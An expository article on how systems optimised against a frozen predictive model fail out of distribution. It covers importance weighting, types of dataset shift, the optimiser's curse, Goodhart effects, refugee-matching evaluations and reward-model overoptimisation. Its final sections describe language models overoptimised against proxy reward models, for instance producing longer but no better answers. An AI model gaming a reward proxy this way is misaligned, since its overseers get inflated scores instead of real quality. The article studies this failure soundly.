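# Out-of-distribution robustness of systems optimised against a fixed predictive model

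## Fixed predictive models and the ways their inputs shift

Out-of-distribution robustness is how well a system maintains its performance on inputs that were rare or absent in the data used to build it. In a two-stage system, engineers first fit a predictive model to past data and freeze it, then use some procedure to pick a decision, design or policy that the model scores well. Such a system can fail because the world has changed since the data were collected, or because the procedure's choices expose the model to inputs that nobody tested it on.

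For example, an umbrella shop has three years of daily records of the weather, the price and the number of umbrellas sold. An analyst uses them to fit a model that predicts sales from weather and price, then leaves it unchanged, which makes it a fixed predictive model. Each evening a program computes the profit that the model predicts for each possible order for the next day, and sends the supplier the order with the highest figure. The program is the optimiser, which means any procedure that picks things because a model scores them well, whether it is an elaborate search or a sorted list. The order is the decision, and the outcome is what customers buy and what the shop earns. An order's predicted profit is its proxy score, and the profit it actually brings is its true value. The program can compute only the proxy score, although the owner cares about true value.

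### Three settings

In the umbrella shop, a model predicts something the decision-maker does not control, and a decision rule turns the prediction into an action. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) studies a general version of this problem with a vector of uncertain costs *c*. The planner observes a set of covariates *z* (input variables) and must choose an action that does well under the distribution of *c* given *z*.

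In other cases, the thing chosen is itself the model's input. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a protein engineer who has laboratory measurements of the fitness of many sequences, where fitness is any number that expresses how desirable a protein is, such as its brightness. She fits a regression model to the measurements and searches for a new sequence that the model rates above all of them. A model that stands in for an experiment in this way is called a surrogate, and a reward model similarly stands in for human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the usual procedure: annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, the reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and further training pushes a language model towards answers that score highly. The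 language model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the response.

A learned simulator, or world model, predicts the next state of a system from the current state and an action. Engineers can then train a policy in the simulator instead of on a real robot or chemical plant. The simulator's inputs are the states the policy reaches and the actions it takes, and from the second step onwards those states are the simulator's own predictions.

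In all three settings, engineers may fit several models to the same task and use them as an ensemble. Disagreement among the models is a sign of uncertainty, though Fannjiang and colleagues note that it comes without formal guarantees.

### Expected loss and importance weights

Let *x* be the model's input, *y* the outcome and *f(x)* the prediction. A loss function ℓ(*f(x)*, *y*) gives the cost of a wrong prediction, for instance the number of umbrellas by which the forecast missed. The training distribution *p* is the joint probability distribution of *x* and *y* from which the data came, and the deployment distribution *q* is the one that the system meets in use. Each has its own expected loss:

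L_p(f) = E_p[ℓ(f(x), y)]  and  L_q(f) = E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)].

A test on held-out records estimates L_p. What the shop has to live with is L_q.

Suppose that half the days in the records were wet, and that the forecast misses by an average of 5 umbrellas on dry days and 20 on wet days. The expected loss under the training distribution is then 12.5. If it rains on 80% of days the following year, the expected loss rises to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 17. The model's average error on each kind of day is unchanged, but the expected loss is higher because there are more wet days, on which the model was always less accurate.

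The old records already contain enough to predict that figure of 17. Define the importance weight of a case as the ratio of its two densities, w(x, y) = q(x, y) / p(x, y). Multiplying and dividing by *p* inside the sum gives

L_q(f) = Σ q ℓ = Σ p (q / p) ℓ = E_p[w ℓ],

with integrals in place of sums where the variables are continuous. In the example dry days receive the weight 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and wet days 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and the weighted average over the old records is 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 20 = 17. For a model that is already frozen, the identity offers a way to estimate its loss in new conditions from old data. An analyst who still has the model to fit can minimise the weighted loss instead of the plain one.

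Whether the weighted fit is worth using depends on the model. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), Kanamori and Shimodaira show that an ordinary fit is heavily biased when the inputs shift and the model is too simple to express the true relation. Weighting removes this bias as the sample grows, but with finite samples it tends to increase the variance, and the increase can be large.

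A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of records as the actual number divided by the mean squared weight. With the weights above, 1,000 records have an effective number of about 735. If only 1% of the recorded days were wet, each wet day would carry a weight of 80, the effective number would fall to about 16, and the ten wet days would supply four fifths of the total weight. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) makes the same point about fitting, where a few training examples, or even one, can dominate the resulting predictor. It adds that the known finite-sample guarantees require the squared weight to have a finite mean, a condition that often fails in practice.

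The weights are seldom known. One can estimate both densities and divide, but Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, point out that good estimates of two densities may not give a good estimate of their ratio. A popular alternative is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs and convert its odds into a density ratio. This estimate also becomes erratic as the distributions move apart.

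### Inputs with no training density

All of this assumes that the training data contain some cases of every kind that will appear in deployment. The formal condition is absolute continuity, which requires that any event with probability zero under *p* also have probability zero under *q*. Tasche (2026) makes this his main assumption in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* and calls it rather strong. The support of a distribution is the set of cases to which it gives positive density, and when absolute continuity fails, there is support mismatch.

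Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the importance-weighted training loss equals the deployment loss when the training support covers the deployment support. Otherwise, the weighted loss is strictly smaller for every model, provided that the loss function is always positive. This is because the weighted loss includes only cases that the training distribution can produce, so it omits the positive loss on all the others.

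Suppose the shop's new year has 20% dry days, 70% wet days and 10% snowy days, the records contain no snow, and the forecast misses by 60 umbrellas when it snows. The true expected loss is 1 + 14 + 6 = 21, but the weighted records give 1 + 14 = 15. An analyst who knew the densities exactly might notice that the weights average 0.9 instead of 1, but many procedures rescale them to average 1, which raises the estimate to about 16.7 and removes the warning. No method can recover the error of 60 from the old records. On snowy days the forecast depends on the model's form and how it happens to extrapolate.

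A fixed model can predict well on inputs outside the region its training data covered, but the training data can't show whether it will. In a toy classification task, Fang and colleagues drew training data from the left half of a two-by-two grid of squares and test data from the whole grid. The weighted classifier did well in one version of the task and failed completely in another.

Lenders have long faced this problem, because a bank has no repayment records for applicants its previous model rejected, and so they are missing from the data for the next model (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012, *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*). The difference between zero and very low density also matters less in practice than in theory. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) lists both support mismatch and very large density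 ratios as conditions in which reweighting performs poorly.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Any joint distribution p(x, y) factorises as either p(y | x) p(x) or p(x | y) p(y). The usual types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed. The terminology has varied a lot, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues list half a dozen names for the general phenomenon alone, but the definitions below are now fairly standard.

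Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same, as in the rainy year. The table shows the number of days per hundred, and "high" means a day of high demand.

| Weather | Training: low / high | Share high | Deployment: low / high | Share high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 40 / 10 | 20% | 16 / 4 | 20% |
| Wet | 10 / 40 | 80% | 16 / 64 | 80% |

A model that correctly gives the probability of high demand as 20% on dry days and 80% on wet days stays correct when only the proportion of wet days changes. Covariate shift of this kind does harm only through inputs where the model was already wrong or had no data. Hence, as Fannjiang and Listgarten observe, the problem disappears to the extent that the model captures the true causal mechanism, though they add that in practice nobody has the true causal model.

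In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. Moreno-Torres and colleagues apply this category only to problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms. One example is a clinic that predicts infection from fever, before and during an epidemic, with patients counted per hundred.

| Patient | Training: no fever / fever | Share with fever | Deployment: no fever / fever | Share with fever |
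|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 40 / 10 | 20% | 16 / 4 | 20% |
| Infected | 10 / 40 | 80% | 16 / 64 | 80% |

The figures are the same as in the umbrella shop example, but with input and outcome swapped. In the old data, 10 of the 50 patients without fever had the infection, so the fixed model gives such a patient a 20% probability of infection. In the epidemic, 16 of the 32 patients without fever have it, or 50%. The disease causes fever exactly as often as before, but the model now gives every patient the wrong probability. Anyone who knows the new infection rate can calculate the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule.

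In concept shift, p(y | x) changes and, in the pure case, p(x) stays the same. For example, a kiosk across the street might start selling umbrellas whenever it rains.

| Weather | Training: low / high | Share high | Deployment: low / high | Share high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 40 / 10 | 20% | 40 / 10 | 20% |
| Wet | 10 / 40 | 80% | 30 / 20 | 40% |

The weather is the same as before, so inspecting the inputs cannot reveal the change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues judge concept shift the hardest of the three kinds of shift. This makes sense because concept shift changes p(y | x), which is what the model estimates.

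Real shifts can change both factors at once. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such shifts so hard that they called them impossible to solve for the time being. That was too pessimistic for at least one family, in which the importance weight is a function of *x* times a function of *y*. Tasche shows that each shift in this family amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. He also notes that a sample of new inputs without outcomes does not by itself determine which shift in the family has occurred.

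Support mismatch also causes a problem for the definitions. The shop's records cannot show whether the relation between snow and sales has changed, because they contain no such relation. Chen and Xia (2026) make this precise in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Probability theory determines p(y | x) only where *p* puts some mass, so the average difference between the old and new relations can take any value when the deployment inputs include unfamiliar ones. They instead pair each deployment input mainly with nearby training inputs and compare the outcomes across the pairs. The result is well defined, but it depends on how one measures the distance between inputs.

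### External and optimiser-induced shift

The three types describe what changes in the distribution, but not who or what changed it. The cause is at least as important for a system that optimises against its model.

An external shift is a change that the system did not cause. The rain, the epidemic and the kiosk are examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes another, in which a vision model trained on daytime images is deployed at night. Some external shifts are present from the first day because the training sample was biased, while others arise later.

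Optimiser-induced shift comes from choosing whatever the model scores highly. In the shop example, suppose the program sets the price as well as the order. Prices in the records ran from 8 to 12 euros, and within that range sales fell by two umbrellas for each extra euro, so the model predicts sales of 100 − 2 × price. Predicted revenue, price × (100 − 2 × price), is highest at 25 euros, with 50 umbrellas sold and takings of 1,250 euros. The records contain no sales at that price. If only ten people would pay it, the true takings are 250 euros, against roughly 900 at the old price of 12. The weather and the customers have not changed, but the program chose a price outside the data because the predicted revenue was higher there. Such a search also tends to find inputs that the model scores too highly.

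An optimiser can do this only through the model's input variables. While the program chose only the size of the order, it could not influence the weather or the price, and external shift was the main danger. Customers can still react to what a system does, such as by shopping early once they notice that prices rise with the rain. With a surrogate, a reward model or a learned simulator, the optimiser chooses much or all of the input, and shift is part of the purpose. According to Fannjiang and Listgarten, most machine learning researchers observe distribution shift passively, whereas designers induce it deliberately, because a protein with properties beyond those in the data must come from a different distribution.

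Fannjiang and colleagues named and defined this statistical structure as feedback covariate shift. The training data are drawn independently from one distribution. A model is fitted to those data, and a search using the model determines a new distribution of inputs. A test input is then drawn from the new distribution, and its outcome from the same p(y | x) as before. This is a covariate shift because the search does not change the fitness of a given sequence. Unlike in ordinary covariate shift, the test inputs depend on the training data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the definition to many steps, where each new input may depend on everything observed so far.

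Because of this dependence, the importance weights are functions of the data set, since another sample would have led to another model and other designs. An engineer therefore cannot simply reuse the training records to estimate the loss on the designs. She can avoid this problem by using records held out from both the fitting and the search, for which the designs are like any other deployment distribution. She also cannot prepare the model for the designs in advance, because their distribution does not exist until the model does. Fannjiang and Listgarten call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma. They also note that a computer can generate as many designs as needed if the search takes little enough compute, which makes the density ratio easier to estimate than it would be for a shift whose inputs she has to wait to observe.

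The size of an optimiser-induced shift also depends on the amount of optimisation. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) predicts that the shift will worsen the longer the optimisation runs, and *Beyond the training set* (2023) reports a protein search in which most of the late designs no longer met basic requirements for a working protein.

A common measure of the distance is the KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log(q / p)], the average logarithm of the importance weight under the deployment distribution. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The rainy year lies 0.19 nats from the shop's records. The divergence is infinite if *q* gives positive probability to inputs that are impossible under *p*, such as the price of 25 euros.

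Optimiser-induced shift is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training sample and worse on fresh cases from the same distribution. A model that does not overfit can still fail on the inputs that the optimiser picks. Testing on held-out data detects overfitting, but it would not have detected the fault in the price model, which may predict sales perfectly on every held-out day with a price between 8 and 12 euros.

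Adversarial examples are a closer comparison. An outside attacker chooses inputs to make the model err, often by slightly changing an ordinary image or message, whereas an optimiser looks for high scores and produces errors as a by-product. The resulting inputs can look much alike, and *Beyond the training set* calls its failed late designs adversarial sequences. But the system's owner also owns the optimiser and can restrain, redirect or stop it, and has no such power over an attacker.

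## Why optimisation selects a model's errors

A search can select an option whose predicted value is too high even when every option lies well inside the training data. Suppose the umbrella shop compares ten suppliers whose umbrellas would all earn the same profit. The predicted profits still differ a little because the model learned from noisy records. The program picks the supplier with the highest prediction, which is very probably too high, since only its error put this supplier ahead of the others. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Other writers call it the winner's curse, after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating the prize.

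### The optimiser's curse

Let option *i* have true value μ_i and proxy score V_i = μ_i + ε_i, where the error ε_i averages zero, so that no single score is biased. The optimiser takes the option with the highest score. Call this winner *w*, and let *b* be the option that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the winner's score is too high on average. It comes down to one line:

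E[V_w] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_w].

The winner's score is never below that of *b*, the score of *b* is right on average, and no option is worth more than *b*. The winner's expected score is therefore at least as high as its expected true value. The difference, E[V_w − μ_w], is the expected disappointment, which is zero only if the errors never change which option scores highest.

If all *n* options are worth 0 and the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's score is entirely error and equals the largest of the *n* draws. Its mean is 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. The mean keeps rising with *n*, but more and more slowly, and it never exceeds √(2 ln *n*).

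Usually some options really are better than others. Let the true values also vary, with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2, half from real differences and half from noise, and an option with score V has an expected true value of V/2. This holds for the winner too, because the optimiser selects using only the scores.

| Options | Winner's score if all are worth 0 | Winner's score if values vary | Winner's true value if values vary |
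|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Half of the winner's apparent advantage is real, and a wider search still finds better options. In this simple case, the winner's curse makes the forecast for the chosen option too high, but the choice is still the best that can be made from the scores.

Clear differences between the options also weaken the curse. Smith and Winkler (2007) computed the expected disappointment for three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, with errors of standard deviation 1. This disappointment falls from 0.85 at distance 0 to 0.54 at distance 1 and 0.07 at distance 3. These figures correct a simulation error in their original article, which gave 0.22 at distance 1. Consistent with this, *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared ways of estimating the winner's effect in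 randomised experiments and found that the raw estimate did best when the treatments differed a lot. Methods that choose the winner on one part of the data and evaluate it on another did best when the treatments were similar.

The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed is Bayesian. If true values have mean *m* and variance τ², and the error of option *i* has variance σ_i², its expected true value given its score is

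m + [τ² / (τ² + σ_i²)] (V_i − m).

Each score moves towards the mean, and noisier scores move further. The ranking can change only if the error variances differ. For example, with *m* = 0 and τ² = 1, an option with a score of 3 and an error variance of 4 has an expected value of 0.6, while one with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6. An optimiser that ranks by raw score picks the first option, which has the lower expected value.

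A model's errors tend to be largest on out-of-distribution inputs, where it had the least data. These inputs are therefore over-represented among the highest scores, even if the model underrates them as often as it overrates them. The correction also requires the analyst to know how large the errors are on those inputs. Repeating a query to a frozen model can't average the error away, because the model returns the same score each time.

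### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relation between a goal and the proxy used for it, and distinguishes four kinds. Any selection changes the input distribution somewhat, but only some of the four kinds require inputs absent from the training data.

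Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimiser's curse, in which selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, so the team gains something, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. This effect can occur within the training distribution, since every candidate may be the kind of player that the team has seen many times. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable, whereas *Embedded Agency* considers it the easiest kind to beat, by using Bayes' rule. Both are right, because shrinking the scores corrects the forecast but does not show which of the tall candidates can play. The harm depends on the errors, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves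 that further optimisation can reduce the true value when the errors are long-tailed.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes towards cases where the old relation no longer holds, so it leaves the training distribution by definition. The shop's price of 25 euros is an example, since any curvature in sales was too slight to notice at the recorded prices. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency and separate it from a change of regime, in which the world works differently beyond some boundary. Wind speed, for instance, depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. More data at the recorded prices would improve the shop's model, but more data from near the ground would not help predict wind speed above the boundary layer.

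Causal Goodhart occurs when the optimiser changes something that was correlated with the goal but did not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a reward model trained on answers in which the informative ones are both longer and better. The reward model may learn to score length, and a language model trained against it then writes longer answers that are no better. Each answer can have an ordinary length, but long answers with little information were rare in the data. The type of shift depends on what the reward model takes as input. If it registers only length, this is concept shift, because the relation between input and quality has changed. If it also registers information, this can be covariate shift, because the relation can stay the same while the inputs move to an unfamiliar region.

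Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. Such an agent can produce any of the other effects, so it may or may not take the system outside its data. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Dead cobras then no longer indicated a shrinking wild population, although each cobra the breeders delivered looked like any other.

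### Four reasons to trust a predicted gain

An organisation about to adopt an optimised policy wants to know how much it will gain. Its records contain only the outcomes of past decisions, and the new policy would often have decided differently. The common solution is model-based evaluation, which fills in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for articles that estimate a model, optimise a decision with it and report the improvement. A language model screened 875 abstracts, and the researchers read the 111 that remained and kept 55. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation, and in 35 of the 53 the same model chose the policy and evaluated it. The survey covers one journal and only articles whose abstracts report a gain,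 so it cannot show how common the practice is elsewhere.

Many of the articles gave no justification. Those that did mostly relied on one of four premises: the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated; past decisions were random; the model family is rich enough to contain the truth; or separate samples were used to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Together these premises make it plausible that the predicted gain is about right, because a good model has little bias and separate samples stop the policy from exploiting chance errors in the evaluation.

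To see where the argument fails, let *x* describe a person and *t* a decision. Let Q*(x, t) be the true expected outcome and Q(x, t) the evaluating model's prediction, with error R = Q − Q*. If the policy π assigns the decision π(x), model-based evaluation reports the average of Q(x, π(x)), and its bias is

E[R(x, π(x))].

A held-out test measures the size of R over the recorded decisions, but the bias depends on R over the decisions the new policy makes. This is the same gap as between L_p and L_q, except that the policy chose its decisions because Q, or a model much like it, is high for them.

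**Accuracy and calibration.** Bastani and colleagues construct a case with a single treatment, such as a dose between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line to a peak just below the maximum dose, then drops to 0. If the peak is 1, at a dose of 0.99, and an analyst with unlimited, noise-free data fits a straight line through the origin, the line explains 96% of the variance in outcomes. Its highest prediction is 0.995, at a dose of 1, where the true outcome is 0. A calibration check compares predictions with average outcomes among cases with similar predictions, and it hardly reveals the problem. If the analyst sorts the doses into ten equal groups, the top group has an average prediction of 0.945 and an average outcome of 0.909. A check of only the top 1% of doses would expose the error, but few people check a model that closely when it fits so well.

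The doses in this example were assigned at random, which rules out confounding, such as a habit among doctors of giving larger doses to healthier patients. But a straight-line model still cannot fit a curved response. Randomisation spreads the data evenly over the doses, so only 1% of the records fall at doses where the model is badly wrong, while the optimiser chooses only those doses.

Splitting the data removes chance errors but not errors shared by the models fitted to the two samples. For the suppliers at the start of this section, new records have independent errors, so a new estimate of the winner's profit is right on average. In the dose example, a second sample gives the same line, with the same error in the same place.

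Even where splitting works, it leaves less data for each step. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) derives a formula that estimates the optimistic bias from a single fit and subtracts it. In a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, the naive estimate understated the risk objective and five-fold cross-validation overstated it, while the corrected estimate followed the true curve closely. However, the paper's main setting is more favourable than the dose example, because the choice of portfolio does not affect the returns. Each day's returns therefore show what any portfolio would have earned, whereas a patient's record shows the outcome of only one dose.

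**A rich model family.** A flexible model can fit a curve, which would solve the problem with the dose. But flexible models need regularisation, a penalty or restriction that keeps them from fitting noise, and regularisation introduces its own errors. In a second construction by Bastani and colleagues, an agency sends refugees to location A or B. Each person has one characteristic *x*, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected outcome is *bx* in both places, with *b* > 0, so the choice of location doesn't affect it. Nearly everyone in the records went to B.

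The analyst fits a linear model with a term for *x* and another for *x* that applies only in B. This model can represent the true relationship. But hardly anyone in the records went to A, so the two terms are almost identical in the data. The data therefore determine the sum of their coefficients, *b*, but barely constrain how it is divided. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which is smallest when each is *b*/2. The fitted model correctly predicts *bx* in B but wrongly predicts *bx*/2 in A, which makes A look better for anyone with negative *x*. A policy that sends these people to A has a predicted gain of *b*/(2√(2π)), about 0.2*b* per person, and a true gain of zero. The model still predicts the old records well, because nearly all of them come from B. A separate evaluation model fitted to a second sample divides the coefficients the same way, so it predicts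 the same false gain.

All four premises hold here, so even together they cannot guarantee an honest estimate. The construction works only if location A stays rare relative to the strength of the penalty, so the proof makes A rarer as records accumulate. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the curse disappears as the sample grows without limit if the model is well specified and the other premises hold. Whether the curse is large in a real application is an empirical question.

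### A simulation in which no gain was possible

Their application was refugee resettlement. In 2018, Bansak and others proposed assigning refugees in the United States and Switzerland to the places where a model predicted they had the best chance of employment, and a second group later built a similar system for an American agency. Both groups evaluated their policies with the same models they had used to choose them. The reported gains in employment ranged from 22% to 75% of the existing rate.

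Bastani and colleagues simulated a refugee population resembling the American one, with 43 locations. Each refugee's probability of finding work was the average of a personal effect and a location effect. As long as every location is full, moving refugees around changes who finds work but not the total of the personal effects or of the location effects, so the expected employment rate stays the same. They trained each model on 33,000 simulated refugees, optimised the placement of 1,000 others and repeated the placement 250 times.

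The 2018 method, which fits gradient-boosted decision trees separately for each location, predicted gains of around 60%. A penalised logistic regression and a type of random forest predicted smaller gains. Refitting the models on resampled training data, as the second group had done to show that its results were stable, did not reduce the regression's false gain. It reduced the boosted trees' false gain, which remained large, and removed most of the random forest's. Bastani and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by these results, because other versions of the simulation reversed the order.

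The simulation shows that the method can estimate a large gain when there is none, but not that this happened in 2018, since real refugees may well differ in which places suit them. Determining whether it did requires an estimate of the gain that does not rely on the model.

### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting uses only the people whom the old process happened to send where the new policy would have sent them. Let A_i be the location that person *i* actually went to, g_i the one that the new policy chooses, Y_i the observed outcome, and π_i the probability that the old process would send this person to g_i. The estimate of the new policy's average outcome is

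(1/N) Σ 1(A_i = g_i) Y_i / π_i,

where 1(A_i = g_i) equals one if the two locations agree and zero otherwise. If the old process sent people to a location with probability 5%, each match there counts for twenty people. Over repeated random assignments, person *i* is a match with probability π_i and then contributes the outcome at g_i divided by π_i. The two factors cancel, which leaves exactly the outcome at g_i. The factor 1/π_i is an importance weight, with the old assignment as the training distribution and the new one as the deployment distribution.

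No prediction enters the formula, so the optimiser's choice of overrated placements cannot inflate the result. A placement that looked good only because of a model error contributes the actual outcomes of people placed there. The outcomes used to evaluate the policy must not be used to choose it, or chance errors can inflate the result again. Here, a simple split between training and test data is enough to prevent this. The method also assumes that the old process did not use information about people's prospects that the analyst lacks, that every placement under the new policy had some chance of occurring under the old process, and that one person's placement does not affect another's outcome.

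The weighted estimate has a high variance. If the new policy fills each of K locations to its old share, the variance for a yes-or-no outcome such as employment is about (K − 1) r / N, where r is the employment rate under the new policy and N is the number of refugees in the test set. With 43 locations, 1,000 refugees and an employment rate of 34%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±23 points. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 36,000 refugees in the test set alone. A common variant, which divides by the total weight of the matches instead of by N, lowers the standard error to about 10 points and the required test set to about 24,000 refugees. In the simulation, the weighted estimates were centred on the right answer but varied too widely to be useful.

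An extension called augmented inverse probability weighting begins with the model's prediction for each person and uses the matches only to correct it:

(1/N) Σ [ Q(x_i, g_i) + 1(A_i = g_i) (Y_i − Q(x_i, A_i)) / π_i ].

If the probabilities are right, the estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the model is. A good model makes the corrections small, which reduces the variance.

Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with what they call medium data. A model trained on few records is visibly unstable and nobody trusts it, while very many records make weighting precise enough to check the model. Medium data is enough to produce a model that passes every standard test, but not enough for an independent check that could show it is wrong. They place refugee matching, with roughly 30,000 records, in this range.

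### The refugee gains re-estimated

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the researchers concerned before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), where they re-evaluated the 2018 assignments with both kinds of weighting. They also trained new models, based on Bayesian regression trees, and tested them on everyone the agency had placed in 2016. The agency had assigned these refugees nearly at random. To limit the variance, some analyses merged all locations that received less than 1% of arrivals.

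The table shows four of their ten analyses, as gains in percentage points over an observed employment rate of about 34%, with 95% intervals.

| Data | Model-based | Weighted | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 assignments | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| 2018 assignments, small locations merged | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| 2016 arrivals, new models | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
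| 2016 arrivals, small locations merged | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

Every estimate in the ten analyses is positive, and the model-based figure is not consistently the highest. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's curse did not drive the original results. The evidence favours a real gain, but less strongly than that conclusion suggests. Four of the ten intervals from plain weighting include zero. On the 2018 assignments, the interval is so wide that the true gain could be half or twice what the model predicted. The ten analyses also reuse many of the same people and outcomes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent analyses would be. An average gain also does not rule out losses for some groups. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* argues that for some pools of refugees, this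 kind of matching would have led to less employment than the earlier policy.

Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation may have protected their models by pulling predictions towards the average, so that they understated the differences between locations. In the example of locations A and B, however, regularisation created the false gain. The effect depends on what the penalty pulls towards. If the ridge penalty had applied only to the term that distinguishes B from A, the fitted model would have shown no difference between the two places, and there would have been no false gain. Fitting a separate model for each location can create false differences, because the model for a small location may understate a relation that the model for a large one captures in full. The 2018 models were fitted separately, but the new ones avoid some of this risk by pooling the small locations.

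Weighting was possible here because the agency had already sent people to every location, more or less at random. Weighting fails if the old process followed a fixed rule, because the placements the rule never made have probability zero. The shop cannot use it to evaluate a price of 25 euros, and a protein engineer cannot use it for a sequence nobody has made. The only independent check on such choices is to try them and measure the result.

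## Learned reward models and design surrogates under optimisation

Measuring how well an optimised language model behaves is expensive, because people have to rate its answers at many stages of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, avoided this expense by using another model in place of the human raters. The paper reports the founding experiment on overoptimisation, which means optimising so far that the true value falls while the proxy score still rises.

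### A model in place of the raters

The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as their standard of truth and called it the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores throughout.

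They used two optimisation methods. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning updates the model step by step. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy rated a sponge as the best of 10 answers and a description of a tornado as the best of 100. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many.

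The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the initial one. For best-of-*n* a short calculation gives this distance. Let *u* be the share of the initial model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* answers it has density *n*u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the two densities. Hence

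KL = E[log(n u^(n−1))] = log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log *u* averages −1/*n* for the best of *n*.

### The two curves and their peaks

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the initial policy's gold score to 0. The fitted curves for the gold score are

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-*n*, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Roughly, α expresses how much each unit of distance gains at first and β how fast the gain wears off. Their values depend on the proxy and on the method. Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero:

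- For best-of-*n*, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β) and has height α²/(4β). At twice that distance the whole gain has gone.
- For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1) and has height β exp(α/β − 1). The gain has gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

For example, in best-of-*n* with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples.

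| Samples *n* | KL (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With best-of-*n* sampling, ten samples already bring 72% of the largest possible gain, and increasing *n* from 1,400 to 60,000 loses only 7% of that gain. The loss is so small because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous one. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a training run can go far past the point where the gain peaks.

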